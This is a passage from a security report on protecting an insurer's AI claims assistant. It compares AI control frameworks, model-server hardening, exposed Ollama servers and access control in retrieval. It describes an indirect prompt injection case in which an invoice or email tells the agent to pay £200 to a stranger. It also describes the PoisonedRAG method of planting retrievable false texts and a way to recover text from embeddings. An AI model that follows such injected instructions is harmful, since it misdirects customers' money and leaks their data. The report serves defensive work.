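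| SI-03, Malicious Code Protection | Scan attachments for malware | None, if the attachment contains only text |
| SI-04, System Monitoring | Raise an alert when payments suddenly increase | Staff may stop later payments |
| SI-10, Information Input Validation | Check the file's type, size and required fields | Very little, because the invoice is in a valid format |

Only AC-06, the least-privilege control, reliably limits the damage, and only if the insurer reads it broadly. On a narrower reading, the insurer gives the agent a login for the payment system because the agent needs access to it. This also counts as least privilege, in the sense that the agent can't log in to the payroll system.

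SAFE-AI's baseline column places all six of these controls, and 78 of the full hundred, in the moderate baseline. An insurer that meets that baseline would have had every control listed against indirect prompt injection in place before it installed the assistant. The list is still useful, because Kressel and colleagues want assessors to look at familiar controls again with AI in mind. But the protection depends on how the insurer applies each control, which a list of control numbers doesn't show.

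The interview questions fill part of this gap. Under AC-06, an assessor asks what prevents a language model from having excessive autonomy, what limits the data it can reach, and how the organisation assigns permissions to plugins. These are good questions to ask about the claims assistant, but the sample answers are templates with blanks for whatever processes and permissions the system's owner has in place. The owner could write either "we instructed the model never to pay other accounts" or "the payment software rejects any other account", and the assessor would need to know already that only the second is a deterministic control.

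Kressel and colleagues acknowledge that the six controls have limits. They write that injected prompts can come from any data source the organisation doesn't control, and that nobody can inspect a model's logic the way an engineer inspects ordinary software. An injected prompt that doesn't look malicious may therefore still work despite the controls.

The mapping also depends on which of the forty threats the reader looks up. Technique AML.T0051 appears under three of them. Direct prompt injection has a shorter list of controls, without least privilege. Content manipulation, which covers documents with altered numbers or formatting and could also cover the hostile invoice, has a third list. It is the only one of the three threats for which Kressel and colleagues suggest human checks to reduce the remaining risk. The three lists contain ten controls in total but share only SI-10, which the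 invoice passes.

Some of the most useful advice for the insurer comes under a fourth threat, excessive agency, which is not linked to AML.T0051. For this threat, Kressel and colleagues recommend giving the model's tools only the functions and permissions they need, requiring human approval for all actions, and enforcing authorisation in the systems the agent calls. As with Google's map, someone who looks up the attack by name will mostly find ways to detect or filter it.

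The entries for resource exhaustion are inconsistent in a stranger way. Kressel and colleagues have one entry for denial of service and another for cost harvesting. Both describe attackers who flood a system or send it inputs that waste computation, and both have the same ATLAS identifier. For the AI platform, the cost-harvesting entry lists denial-of-service protection, resource management and combined log analysis, while the denial-of-service entry lists supply chain controls and component authenticity. There may be a reason, such as tampered components that waste computation, but SAFE-AI doesn't give one. An insurer that looked up "denial of service" could easily miss the obvious step of capping the number of rounds the agent runs on each claim.

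### The AI Controls Matrix and the division of duties

The controls in SP 800-53 apply to an organisation and its system, but several companies often run parts of an AI system. Kressel and colleagues address this with *hybrid controls*, where the organisation implements one part of a control and inherits the rest from its AI supplier. They tell assessors to establish exactly who is responsible for each part. NIST faces the same problem in its draft guidance on AI data centres, SP 800-239, which treats security as a responsibility that operators share with their tenants and with model owners. Mondaq notes, however, that the draft emphasises the operators' obligations more.

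The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, builds this division into its own catalogue, the AI Controls Matrix (AICM). Version 1.1 has 18 domains, from audit and assurance to universal endpoint management (the security of laptops, phones and similar devices). Its *AICMv1.1 Implementation Guidelines for Model Providers (MP)* (2026), released on 22 June, give a specification for each control, guidance for all providers, and a section for model providers.

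A *model provider* develops, trains and distributes the models that others build on. The Alliance distinguishes this role from the application provider, which supplies the finished application, and from an intermediate provider that handles orchestration, the software that connects models to data and tools. A full list of roles also includes the company that supplies the machines and the customer that uses the application.

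The table divides the main duties in the claims assistant along these lines. Its last column shows what would change if the insurer sent its prompts to a company that hosts the model.

| Duty | Role | Owner if the insurer runs the model | Owner if another company hosts it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choose the training data, train the model and test it | Model provider | The model's creator | The model's creator |
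| Verify the weights and framework code before installation | Whoever serves the model | Insurer | Hosting company |
| Patch the model server and restrict access to it | Cloud provider | Insurer | Hosting company |
| Decide which emails enter the index and the prompt | Orchestration provider | Insurer | Insurer |
| Restrict what each tool can do | Orchestration provider | Insurer | Insurer |
| Check the payee and the amount before a payment | Application provider | Insurer | Insurer |
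| Test the complete assistant with hostile invoices | Application provider | Insurer | Insurer |
| Decide which claims need a handler's approval | Customer | Insurer | Insurer |

Moving to a hosted model would relieve the insurer of two of its eight duties, neither of which helps stop the hostile invoice. A hosting company might add a filter for injections, but it can't know which bank account is on a policy.

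The insurer's role is less clear if it tunes the model on its own past claims. Training a model is a model provider's work, but the Alliance defines model providers as companies that develop, train *and* distribute models, and the insurer would not distribute this one. Either way, it makes sense for the insurer to take on the duties for its own training data, since nobody else can check that data.

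Audits show a limit of dividing up duties. The Alliance asks providers to have an independent audit at least once a year and after significant changes, with adversarial testing where applicable. It lists senior management and compliance teams among those who should receive the findings. An insurer that downloaded an open-weight model for free belongs to neither group, and it probably has no contract that lets it ask for the report. Even if it puts the duty in the model creator's row, it can't make the creator carry it out.

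The Alliance also tells each provider to focus its audit on the components, processes and data under its own responsibility. This is fair to the providers, but prompt injection does its damage through the way the parts work together. A model's creator could show that the model resists most of the injections in a test, and a payment company could show that its system accepts only requests with a valid credential. Even if both audits were accurate, the claims assistant could still pay the wrong person, because the agent holds a valid credential and one injection got through. The Alliance does ask providers to coordinate across the model, orchestration and application layers when they fix audit findings, but the insurer would have to test the whole system to find this problem first.

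The guidelines are also less specific to each role than their format suggests. In the first five audit controls, three of the sections for model providers only repeat the shared guidance. Of the other two, one adds that audit policies should cover the model's development, from the selection of training data to validation and testing. The other adds that auditors should concentrate on training data quality, bias, robustness and ethical compliance. General duties such as planning audits probably don't differ much between companies, so the guidance may differ more between roles in the more technical domains.

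### What a match between two frameworks establishes

The insurer may end up with several of these documents at once if its auditor works from SP 800-53, a business partner asks about the Alliance's matrix, and its engineers prefer Google's map. A crosswalk between them saves work by letting the insurer reuse evidence, such as its documentation of the agent's permissions for AC-06, for a matching entry in another framework. A crosswalk can also reveal attacks with no matching control, which are at least worth discussing.

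A match records a judgement that two entries cover the same subject, and people judge differently even when they work from the same catalogue. NIST's outline for predictive AI names 59 controls and enhancements, counting those it lists without details. Only 19 of these are among the hundred in SAFE-AI. This count slightly understates the overlap, because NIST often picks an enhancement where Kressel and colleagues pick the base control. Among base controls alone, 23 of NIST's 44 appear in SAFE-AI, still only just over half.

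Some of this disagreement comes from scope. NIST's outline covers only predictive AI, and NIST calls its list incomplete, while SAFE-AI also covers language models. SAFE-AI includes nine supply chain controls to NIST's two. But scope doesn't explain why SAFE-AI omits SI-15, Information Output Filtering, which NIST lists for predictive models. Filtering output matters at least as much for a language model that writes emails and requests payments. For the claims assistant, SI-15 would be a natural place to record the check that removes image links from the handler's summary.

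The reasons for a match are often missing too. NIST's outline lists attack NISTAML.031 under a control against denial of service and another against data theft. The connection may be that an attacker who sends a model huge numbers of queries can both slow it down and learn how it works. NIST mentions "uncontrolled queries" under the denial-of-service control, which fits this explanation. But readers have to guess, and those who guess differently will implement the controls differently.

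Matches also can't safely be chained. Kressel and colleagues match indirect prompt injection to AC-06 (least privilege), and NIST matches AC-06 to two attacks on predictive models. Those attacks don't necessarily resemble prompt injection, and the same permissions wouldn't necessarily stop all three. Least privilege is useful against so many attacks that it can link almost any two entries. A company that sells compliance software could link five frameworks through controls like this one and produce a table with very few gaps, but the table would be almost no help in judging the security of a particular system.

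Even a good match doesn't show how strong each control is. Suppose the insurer's reinsurer also reports that its AI agent complies with AC-06. The crosswalk would show the two companies as equal even if the insurer's payment software rejects every account except the one on the policy and the reinsurer's agent has a login that can pay anyone.

An insurer can make its crosswalk more informative by attaching a test to each match. To test AC-06, it could replace the model with a script that obeys hidden instructions, then submit an invoice containing one to pay £200 into a stranger's account. If the payment software rejects the request, the control works even when the model fails completely. The same invoice would probably pass the format check under SI-10, and the insurer would record that failure beside the match.

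## RAND's lifecycle guide and the hardening of model servers

A payment system that rejects unknown accounts protects the insurer's money even when a hostile invoice takes over the model, but it doesn't protect the model server, which holds customers' emails in memory while it processes them. Someone who can send requests directly to the server doesn't need an invoice, and some popular serving programs accept requests from anyone who can reach them.

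RAND, a US non-profit research institute, covers this part of the system at length in *AI Security Guide and Risk Assessment Tool* (Hodgson, Schwindt and colleagues, 2026). The guide is for developers, security experts and policy professionals working with any type of AI system. Users answer questions about their system, and the tool suggests controls. RAND doesn't intend the guide to replace compliance frameworks, so the insurer would use it alongside SP 800-53.

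### How RAND organises the guide

RAND's guide sets out *Baseline Security Controls* that every system must have, and lifecycle controls that explain how to implement or extend them in each of four phases. In the design phase, an organisation secures its algorithms, data, staff and computing power. It protects training and evaluation in the develop phase, the weights and the interfaces to them in the deploy phase, and the live system in the operate phase.

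RAND sorts the controls into fifteen families, eleven of which appear in all four phases. Access control, for example, covers who can read the weight files during deployment and who can send requests to the model during operation. RAND repeats these families because a gap in any one phase can undermine the whole system.

Tables for each phase connect controls to attacks, and each row gives a code, an action, the threats it mitigates and a reason. The action in row II.RMRL-1, for instance, is to limit how many requests one source can send in a given period, and RAND ties it to three threats, including denial of service. The threats come from several OWASP lists and from the Berryville Institute of Machine Learning (BIML). The reasons are short, but they leave readers less to guess than NIST's outline does.

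Organising by phase is less convenient for someone securing one machine. RAND puts the firewall for on-premises computers under design, the protection of weight files under deploy, and limits on requests under operate. The operate phase has separate tables for internal and external products. In the internal table, RAND advises restricting the model's interface to authorised users. Its advice to give each application its own access token appears only in the external table. The insurer should read both tables because employees use the claims assistant and strangers write to it.

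RAND also ranks the controls by a weighted sum of the threats each one addresses, and offers the ranking as a starting point. This method favours controls that address many threats. In the internal table, RAND links regular monitoring of the model's interface to nineteen threats and the limit on requests to three. With equal weights, monitoring would rank far higher, even though it only detects a flood of requests, which the limit stops.

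The ranking suits an AI company better than it suits the insurer. RAND's short list for model weights has six controls, all mainly meant to prevent theft. The insurer runs a model that anyone can download, so it has more reason to worry about altered files and attacks on old software. The controls against these dangers appear only in the appendix, in RAND's full table of nineteen controls for weights. RAND does warn that priorities will differ between organisations.

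The threat codes are a smaller problem. RAND's tables list LLM06 as sensitive information disclosure, LLM08 as excessive agency and LLM10 as model theft. These codes come from OWASP's original 2023 list, which OWASP has since renumbered. In the 2025 edition, LLM08 covers weaknesses in the searchable indexes used for retrieval, so an engineer who looked it up there to learn why she should restrict the model's network access would find the wrong risk. RAND prints each threat's name beside its code, so a careful reader can catch the mismatch, but software that matches frameworks by code alone can't. RAND includes the year in its codes for OWASP's separate list of interface risks, as in "API4:2023", and doing the same for the LLM codes would have prevented the confusion.

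### What each control on the server blocks

RAND often gives a control only one line. *Deploying AI Systems Securely* (April 2024), which the US National Security Agency (NSA) wrote with CISA, the FBI and agencies from four other countries, fills in some of the detail. It predates most of the guidance on agents, but it is meant for organisations that, like the insurer, run somebody else's model on their own machines.

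A *gateway* is a program that checks a caller's credentials before passing a request to the model server. It stops an outsider who has found the server's address from using the model or changing what is installed. The NSA recommends both authentication (checking who is calling) and authorisation (checking what that caller may do). With both, the insurer could let the claims assistant request text but not install or delete models. A gateway can't stop an attacker with a stolen token, but it can limit what that token permits.

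Network isolation stops attackers before they reach the gateway, so it still helps if the gateway has a flaw. A firewall with an allow list drops traffic from every machine not on the list, including an infected laptop in the insurer's own office. RAND also recommends restricting what the model can reach. One reason is *server-side request forgery*, in which an outsider tricks a server into fetching something from an internal address that the outsider can't reach directly. A model server needs no internet connection once the weights are in place, and disconnecting it makes it harder for an intruder to send data out.

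Request limits prevent one caller from overloading the server, but the usual per-source limit, which RAND recommends, works poorly here because the agent sends every request to the insurer's model server. If the limit is high enough for the surge of claims after a storm, one hostile email that keeps the agent replanning could use up the whole allowance. RAND also recommends managing how much computing power any user or request can consume, which suits an agent better. The insurer could cap the length of each prompt and answer and limit the computing power used on each claim. If it rents its machines, it could also cap daily spending, though an attacker could still shut down the service by reaching that cap.

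RAND recommends hashes and digital signatures for the model files. A *hash* is a short code computed from a file, and changing even one byte of the file changes the code. The insurer can detect whether somebody altered a file during download or later on disk by comparing its hash with the one the model's creator published. But an attacker who controls the download page could replace both the file and the published hash. A signature guards against this, because only the holder of the creator's private key can produce it. The NSA also advises storing hashes in a vault away from the model, so that an intruder can't change both. Neither hashes nor signatures detect a model that was already malicious when its creator signed it.

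Some model file formats can carry program code. The best-known example is Python's pickle format, where loading a file can run whatever code its author put in it. The safetensors format stores only numbers and a description of them. None of RAND's nineteen weight controls concerns formats, and the NSA mentions safetensors only as an example of files to encrypt. But the NSA does advise engineers to inspect a downloaded model in a secure development zone, and to scan it for malicious code where approved tools exist, before running it on the company's main network. These checks could catch a program hidden in the file but probably not a harmful tendency hidden in the weights.

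Patching removes known flaws from the serving software. It is urgent once a fix is public, because attackers can compare the old and new versions to find the flaw. The NSA recommends a full evaluation before an organisation deploys a new version of a model, with automatic rollback if something fails. The insurer should keep server patches separate from model updates, so that a security fix doesn't wait for weeks of testing the model on claims.

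RAND and the NSA give less guidance on separating *tenants*, the different users or applications that share a server. RAND's operating controls mostly separate the AI system from the rest of the network. The NSA comes closer by recommending that models run inside hardened containers or virtual machines, which are isolated environments on one physical computer. Suppose the insurer's personnel department put a staff chatbot on the same server. If both applications shared one running program, a flaw that exposed its memory could reveal claimants' emails to an attacker with access only to the chatbot. Separate virtual machines would contain the leak, but each would need its own copy of the model in memory, which is expensive.

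Encryption and strict access rules protect weights from copying. The NSA goes further than RAND and suggests a separate enclave, two-person control over access, and storing the encryption keys in a hardware security module, a device built to guard them. But the server has to decrypt the weights to use them, so an intruder who controls the running server may still get them. If the insurer tunes the model on past claims, this protection becomes worthwhile because the tuned weights could reveal customers' data.

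The NSA recommends logging inputs, outputs, intermediate states and errors, and watching for frequent or repetitive inputs, which may come from an automated attack. RAND adds tamper-evident logs, so that an intruder can't erase evidence without leaving a trace. Logging doesn't block attacks directly, so its benefit depends on somebody acting on the alerts. The NSA therefore also recommends having a way to cut all incoming connections during a major incident.

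### An order of work for the claims assistant

Suppose the insurer serves its model with Ollama, a free program for downloading and running open-weight models, and runs the agent on a second machine. RAND's ranking follows potential risk reduction, but the insurer also has to consider how long each change takes and which changes depend on others. A reasonable order would be:

1. Set the firewall so that only the agent's machine can connect to the model server. This takes minutes and makes every later mistake less dangerous. Then try to connect from outside the company.
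2. Install the latest version of Ollama, and make one engineer responsible for installing later releases.
3. Put a gateway on the server and set Ollama to accept connections only from its own machine, so that every request has to pass through the gateway. Give the claims assistant a token that allows it to generate text and nothing else.
4. Download the model again on an isolated machine. Check its hash, its signature if it has one, and its format, and install that copy.
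5. Move the server into its own virtual machine with no outgoing internet access. Keep the credentials for the mailbox and the payment system on the agent's machine.
6. Cap the length of prompts and answers, and the computation spent on each claim.
7. Send the logs to a third machine, set alerts, and rehearse cutting the connections.
8. Encrypt the weights. This can wait unless the insurer has tuned them.

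Step 3 is easy to get wrong but also easy to test. Help Net Security's *AIMap* (2026) describes a scanner by Aashiq Ramachandran of the security firm Bishop Fox. The scanner sends a request without credentials and checks the reply code. Code 200 means the server accepted the request without a login, while 401 or 403 means it required one. The insurer should test every address on the server, because some may require a login while others don't.

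All eight steps together would still not stop the hostile invoice, because it reaches the model from a permitted machine, with a valid token, in an ordinary request.

### What scans of the internet found

Ollama's users have to take steps 1 and 3 themselves. After a standard installation, Ollama accepts connections only from the machine it runs on, but changing one setting opens it to the internet. The official version for Docker, a popular system for running containers, can also open it. Ollama's interface has no built-in login. *We Scanned 1 Million Exposed AI Services* (The Hacker News, 2026) reports that the security company Intruder found many AI projects that leave authentication off by default.

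Several groups have counted the resulting servers. *Silent Brothers*, a joint project of SentinelLABS and the scanning company Censys, covers 293 days, and The Hacker News (2026) reported its results in January. Xu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Ollama in the Wild*, scanned the internet's standard (IPv4) addresses almost every day for a year. Three news reports cover commercial scans by Censys (Sabin, 2026, *Companies are building with AI — and exposing new security risks*), Mysterium VPN (Paganini, 2026, *The AI Supply Chain Has a Security Problem*) and the security company Rapid7 (Cornelißen, 2026, *Offene Ollama-Server tragen oft fremde Spuren*).

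| Source | Date | What the scan counted | Number |
|---|---|---|---|
| SentinelLABS | 293 days, reported January 2026 | Ollama hosts seen at least once | 175,108 |
| Xu and colleagues | February 2025 to February 2026 | Ollama addresses seen at least once | 152,137 |
| Xu and colleagues | 13 February 2026 | Ollama addresses answering that day | 16,059 |
| Sabin | July 2026 | Systems running any of 44 AI products | Nearly 268,000 |
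| Paganini | September 2026 | AI endpoints of all kinds | 36,769 |
| Cornelißen | 10 November 2026 | Open Ollama servers | 7,675 |

The largest Ollama figures are a poor measure of how many servers are open at any one time. Xu and colleagues saw over nine times as many addresses during the year as on its last day, and about a quarter of the year's addresses appeared on only one day. Some of these were probably the same servers with new addresses. The Censys figure rose by 63 per cent in nine months, but its most common product was n8n, which automates workflows and isn't a model server. Different groups produced the counts of 16,059 and 7,675 with different methods, so the fall doesn't show that owners are closing their servers.

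The Rapid7 scan is the most worrying because it looked for traces left by outsiders and found them on 4,209 of the 7,675 servers (54.8 per cent). On 3,091 servers, the list of installed models contained marker names of a kind that outsiders leave, some of which included the server's own address. On 1,817, someone had loaded a model from a bare numerical address. These traces don't prove theft, and some may come from harmless probes. The scan could also have missed some outsiders, because someone who only used a model would leave nothing in the list.

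SentinelLABS reports that 48 per cent of hosts advertise tool calling, a widely repeated figure. This shows only that the models on those hosts can write requests for tools. SentinelLABS treats it as a sign that the hosts can run code and use other systems, but a host may have no tools connected to it.

The scans also don't show how well insurers or banks protect their servers. SentinelLABS found 56 per cent of hosts on the kind of networks that connect homes and offices, so many probably belong to hobbyists. The scans do show that people often leave out the two simplest controls on the list, the firewall rule and the login. Paganini reports a login check on only 2 per cent of the endpoints, although Mysterium sells a product for protecting connections and has an interest in alarming figures.

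### Two flaws in Ollama

In 2024, researchers disclosed a flaw in Ollama, listed as CVE-2024-37032 in a public register of software flaws, that let an attacker run their own code on the server. Either the firewall rule or the gateway would have kept strangers from exploiting the flaw, updating to version 0.1.34 would have removed it, and a virtual machine would have limited what the attacker's code could reach.

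Many owners did not update. Xu and colleagues found that, among servers that reported a version, the share running one older than the fix rose from 7.88 per cent in February 2025 to 9.27 per cent in February 2026. The most common version over the whole year was 0.1.33, the last release before the fix.

They also followed individual addresses for five flaws, including this one. Depending on the flaw, only 0.43 to 2.90 per cent of addresses with an outdated version had upgraded by the end. Between 30 and 65 per cent had disappeared, which could mean that the owner switched the server off, moved it or put it behind a firewall. The upgrade rates therefore understate how many owners acted on the problem. But even if the highest upgrade rate and the highest disappearance rate applied to the same flaw, fewer than one in ten of the addresses still visible would have upgraded.

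A flaw from 2026 would have been harder to patch promptly. NewMaxx (2026) describes CVE-2026-7482, which let anyone who could reach an Ollama server read parts of its memory with three requests and no login. That memory could contain standing instructions, access keys and other users' conversations. The flaw was in the code that loads GGUF models. GGUF files, like safetensors files, store data rather than executable code, but the program that reads them can still have security flaws.

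Ollama released a fix on 25 February but didn't label it as a security update. The flaw received its CVE number on 28 April, and the security company Cyera disclosed it on 5 May. For about two months, a scanner that looks up CVE numbers could not have flagged the flaw, so an insurer that followed RAND's advice to scan and patch regularly could have seen a clean result and stayed on the old version. Installing every release would have avoided this problem, but automatic updates carry risks too. On 29 April, Striga and CERT Polska published flaws in Ollama's updater for Windows, including a signature check that did not verify anything.

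The firewall and the gateway would have worked throughout those two months, because neither depends on anyone knowing about the flaw. A token that permits only text generation would probably have helped even if an attacker had stolen it, since the flaw was in the part of the program that loads models. If all these defenses had failed, the attacker could have read claimants' emails from the server's memory, but not the credentials for the payment system, which step 5 keeps on another machine.

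## A financial-sector reference architecture and the hardening of retrieval

A fully patched model server behind a good firewall can still reveal one customer's information to another if the prompt contains it, and retrieval largely determines what the prompt contains. The insurer's index holds old emails from all its customers, so the search needs rules about whose emails it may retrieve for each claim.

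The Fintech Open Source Foundation (FINOS) writes for banks and insurers, and covers these rules in more detail than Google's map does. Its *AI Governance Framework* (2026) describes risks and safeguards for generative AI in prose, and reached its third version on 26 October. *AI Governance Framework v1 Released* had earlier announced closer work with Common Cloud Controls, another FINOS project, to help firms prove they have implemented a control. Common Cloud Controls now includes a reference architecture for multi-agent systems, with requirements short enough for an assessor to check one by one. FINOS labels the individual entries "DEV", so they are probably still drafts.

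### From capability to threat to control

The FINOS architecture starts from 25 *capabilities*, or things a system can do, such as agent memory, request routing and vector search. Most capabilities link to some of its 32 threats, and each threat links to one or more of its 23 controls. Each control has two requirements. The insurer has only one agent, so it can skip the entries about agents that talk to each other, but it needs the ones about stored knowledge.

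One of the two capabilities that matter here is the knowledge store, which FINOS defines as repositories of "authoritative information". The insurer's policy clauses fit that description, but a stranger's old email in the same index doesn't.

The other is vector search. An embedding model converts each passage into a vector, a long list of numbers, so that passages with similar meanings get vectors that point in similar directions. It converts the query *q* in the same way, and the store returns the *k* passages *d* with the highest similarity, often measured as

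sim(q, d) = (q · d) / (‖q‖ ‖d‖)

This formula doesn't account for who wrote a passage, who may read it, or whether it is still true, so the insurer has to add checks for all three.

FINOS's *Vector-based semantic retrieval* links vector search to six threats. The table maps these threats to the three controls that deal most directly with the contents of the index: filtering data before indexing, classifying it, and preserving the source's access rights.

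| Threat to vector search | Example in the claims assistant | Filtering linked? | Classification linked? | Access rights linked? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reconstructing text from vectors, or testing whether a document is present | An intruder recovers a claimant's email from a stolen index | No | Yes | Yes |
| Poisoning of the store | A false passage about what the policy covers | No | Yes | Yes |
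| Missing access control, encryption or audit logs | Any employee can query the whole index | No | Yes | Yes |
| Indirect prompt injection | An old email contains an instruction to pay £200 | No | No | No |
| Answers that contradict or exceed the retrieved text | A reply omits an exclusion in the policy | No | No | No |
| Inaccurate, outdated or biased data | A withdrawn clause remains searchable | No | Yes | No |

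FINOS's *Data Filtering From External Knowledge Bases* requires software to scan data for sensitive content before indexing it. This is clearly a retrieval control, but FINOS links it to the model registry, adaptive learning and the guardrails around the model, not to either of the two knowledge capabilities. An engineer who follows the links from vector search therefore never reaches it.

The threat in the third row, FINOS's *Vector-store access-control, encryption, and audit gaps*, covers, among other things, a store without role-based access control (permissions that depend on a person's job). The architecture has a control with almost exactly that name, and its text explicitly covers the vector store, but FINOS oddly doesn't link it to this threat. The three linked controls are classification, encryption and source access rights, so a link to a logging control is missing too. The catalogue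 seems to contain most of what the insurer needs, but the insurer should read all 23 controls and not rely on the links.

The entry on poisoning, FINOS's *Embedding-store poisoning degrades retrieved context*, also assumes that the attacker has write access to the store, which doesn't fit the claims assistant. A customer has no login, but she can send an email, and the insurer's indexing software will write it to the store. *Embedding and Index Poisoning*, in FINOS's separate catalogue for vector databases, covers attacks like this, which use the normal process for adding data. The same catalogue has a control that checks vectors "structurally and numerically" before indexing. That might catch corrupted data or a vector of the wrong length, but the hostile email would pass because the insurer's own embedding model produced a valid vector from it.

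### Preparing documents for the index

Filtering comes first because leaks are hard to undo and some sensitive data never needs to be in the index. In its longer guidance on filtering, FINOS suggests masking sensitive details, cutting whole sections, or replacing values with tokens that only a separate, secure system can translate back. Bank account numbers are an easy case for the claims assistant. The insurer's payment software should take them from the policy record, so the index doesn't need them and the insurer can remove them from every email. Customers' medical details are harder to filter because they sometimes explain why a claim is urgent. FINOS warns that aggressive filtering can make a system useless and that filters will still miss some sensitive data.

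Converting text to vectors doesn't hide it. FINOS cites research that recovered the original text from embeddings with high fidelity. An attacker who can query the store may not need to recover the text. In one of FINOS's examples, the attacker creates a vector for "Company A to acquire Company B" and checks whether the store holds something very close to it. Against the insurer, an attacker might do the same with a person's name and "claim for storm damage". Encryption keeps someone who steals a disk from recovering the text, but it doesn't help against someone who can query the running store. FINOS's vector catalogue therefore also tells builders not to return raw vectors to whoever sends a query.

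The insurer then has to record where each passage came from. FINOS's catalogue for generative AI requires builders to approve each source and document its provenance, and forbids data from unvetted sources in production. Taken literally, that would exclude customer emails, which most of the assistant's work depends on. The insurer could approve the claims mailbox as a source, but that would not vet the thousands of people who write to it. It would be more useful to label each passage with its author, claim number and date, and to mark text that the insurer wrote itself. The retrieval software could then use only the insurer's own text to answer questions about cover. After an attack, an engineer could also find and delete everything a given sender had contributed.

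Access rights need to travel with the text too. An email system may restrict a message to three people, but once software has copied it into an index, that restriction is gone unless somebody copies it as well. In its governance framework, FINOS's *Preserving Source Data Access Controls in AI Systems* describes four ways to do this:

- The vector database stores the rights as tags and enforces them itself.
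- The builder splits the data into separate stores, and gives each user or program access to only some of them.
- The application looks up the user's rights and narrows the search before it runs.
- The retrieval software adds rights to each passage as metadata and uses them to discard passages before the model sees them.

The first and last differ mainly in which program applies the filter. All of them have trouble with documents that are only partly confidential. If a ten-page report has one confidential paragraph, the indexing software may split that paragraph and put half of it in the same passage as public text. The safe rule is to give each passage the strictest restriction that applies to any sentence in it, though this will hide some harmless text.

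Separate stores are the most robust way to keep tenants (groups whose data must not mix) apart. If tenants share a store and only tags distinguish their data, a programmer who forgets the filter in one query exposes everyone's data. FINOS's vector catalogue therefore requires document-level rights on every query path, including searches that combine keywords with vectors. With separate stores, the same mistake exposes only one store. But FINOS also warns that large numbers of stores become unmanageable, and the insurer can hardly run one for each policyholder. It could keep policy clauses in one store, customer emails in a second with a tag for each customer, and the fraud team's notes in a third that the assistant has no credential to access.

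### One query, with and without rights

The requirements for query time are brief. FINOS requires software to filter retrieved text by the requester's entitlements before it reaches the model.

Suppose the customer with the leaking dishwasher writes again: "You paid for the floor at number 12 after their leak. Will you pay for mine?" The assistant searches for the three most similar passages. The ranking below is invented but plausible, because the neighbour's email is about the same event in the same building.

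| Similarity rank | Passage | Who may read it | Ordinary search | Search restricted by rights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The neighbour's email about her leak, with her health problems | The neighbour, claims handlers | In the prompt | Excluded |
| 2 | A note that the plumber may be inflating invoices | Fraud team | In the prompt | Excluded |
| 3 | The current policy clause on leaks | Any policyholder | In the prompt | In the prompt |
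| 4 | The customer's own email about her floor | The customer, claims handlers | Not retrieved | In the prompt |
| 5 | A clause on leaks that the insurer has withdrawn | Nobody | Not retrieved | Excluded |
| 6 | The current clause on floor coverings | Any policyholder | Not retrieved | In the prompt |

An ordinary search gives the model the neighbour's email and the fraud note, and the model might mention either in its reply, even without an attack. If the search enforces access rights, the model receives only the two relevant clauses and the customer's description of her own floor. It then can't confirm what the insurer paid the neighbour, and its answer is probably better too.

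The order of filtering and ranking matters even within the search. If the software picks the three nearest passages first and then removes the forbidden ones, only the clause on leaks remains. This is just as safe as filtering first, but the model would have to answer without knowing what the floor is made of or what the policy says about floors. The builder can fetch more candidates to compensate, or use a database that filters while it searches.

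A harder problem is deciding who the requester is. An email starts the assistant, so there is no logged-in employee whose rights the software can check. If it checks the rights of the assistant's own account, it will approve every passage, because that account builds prompts for everyone's claims and needs access to all of them. The sender's address is unreliable because senders can forge it. The insurer would do better to match the message to an open claim in its own database, search with that policyholder's rights, and send the reply only to the address on file.

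The assistant also writes a summary for the claims handler, who is allowed to read the neighbour's email. If one prompt produces both the summary and the reply, the insurer has to apply the customer's narrower access rights to both. The insurer could instead run a separate search and prompt for each, which takes more computation but lets the handler see more.

Rights also change while the index still carries the old tags, as when a handler moves to another department, or a claim becomes a court case and the file closes to most staff. FINOS suggests checking rights in the source system at query time where possible, which is accurate but slow. A sensible compromise would be to search using the tags, then check the source system for only the few passages returned.

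### Why a check on the finished answer comes too late

FINOS includes a filter that removes forbidden information from replies, but as a second line of defence, not a substitute for restricting what the model reads. In the insurer's case, software can search a reply for the neighbour's name or account number. It is much less likely to catch "we have covered floors in your building before" or "we will need to look closely at this invoice", which both reveal something from a restricted passage without sharing a distinctive phrase with it. FINOS recognises this problem of synthesis, in which a model mixes permitted and forbidden text, and calls preventing it "non-trivial".

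The delay does more harm with an agent because an agent acts before it finishes. By the time the summary reaches a filter, the assistant may already have put the neighbour's details into an email or saved them in a note for later prompts. The details are also in the prompt log. The insurer could filter the email, the note and the log separately, but it would have to recognise the same information in several forms after failing to withhold it in the first place.

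Telling the model in its system prompt to respect access rights is weaker still, and FINOS strongly discourages it because attackers can easily get around such instructions. A filter that removes restricted passages before they reach the prompt is deterministic, and the model can't repeat a passage it never received.

FINOS classifies preserving access rights as a *detective* control, one that finds problems after they happen. It explains that the mechanism itself prevents leaks but that firms also need to audit it. That's true, but the label could lead an insurer that installs preventive controls first to leave this one until after launch.

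### Untrusted text and old text

Permission to read a passage doesn't make its contents safe. FINOS's catalogue for generative AI treats retrieved data, user queries and tool output as untrusted input, which software must validate before passing it to the model. If the check detects an injection, the software must block or clean the text. Because this applies only to injections the check detects, an insurer can meet the requirement with a filter that catches very few. The insurer therefore still needs limits on the payment tool or one of the isolation designs that keep untrusted text away from the part of an agent that plans actions.

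The check should run both when text enters the index and when it leaves. FINOS also wants software to reject, redact or flag malicious content at ingestion. This takes less computation than checking on every query, and an employee can review a suspicious email before it is indexed. But emails indexed in June never passed through a filter installed in November. Checking again at retrieval means the improved filter may catch the malicious ones.

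Outdated text can cause problems even without an attacker. In the example, the withdrawn clause ranked fifth, and a slightly different question might have put it first. FINOS's *Data Quality and Classification* requires checking that data is current and accurate, and quarantining data that fails. For policy clauses, the insurer can store start and end dates and exclude clauses that are out of force from the search. It can't delete old clauses, because a claim from last year falls under last year's policy.

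When the insurer deletes data such as a former customer's emails, it also has to find the copies, because removing an email from the mailbox leaves its passages and vectors in the index. FINOS's warning about leaks also covers prompt logs and caches. If a cache reuses an earlier answer whenever a new question looks similar, a second customer can get the first customer's answer without the system running a search or checking access rights. The insurer should keep a separate cache for each customer or not cache personal answers.

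The notes in the assistant's memory should be treated the same way, each with an author, a claim number and an expiry date. FINOS lists poisoned memory as a threat but links only one control to it.

### Poisoned document stores

FINOS's example of store poisoning is *PoisonedRAG*, an attack that Zou, Geng and colleagues published in 2024. The attacker picks a question and the false answer that the system should give. Each planted text has to rank among the top *k* for that question and, once in the prompt, lead the model to the false answer. An attacker who can't see inside the search system can get a text into the top *k* by starting it with the question. The rest of the text, which another language model can write, supports the false answer.

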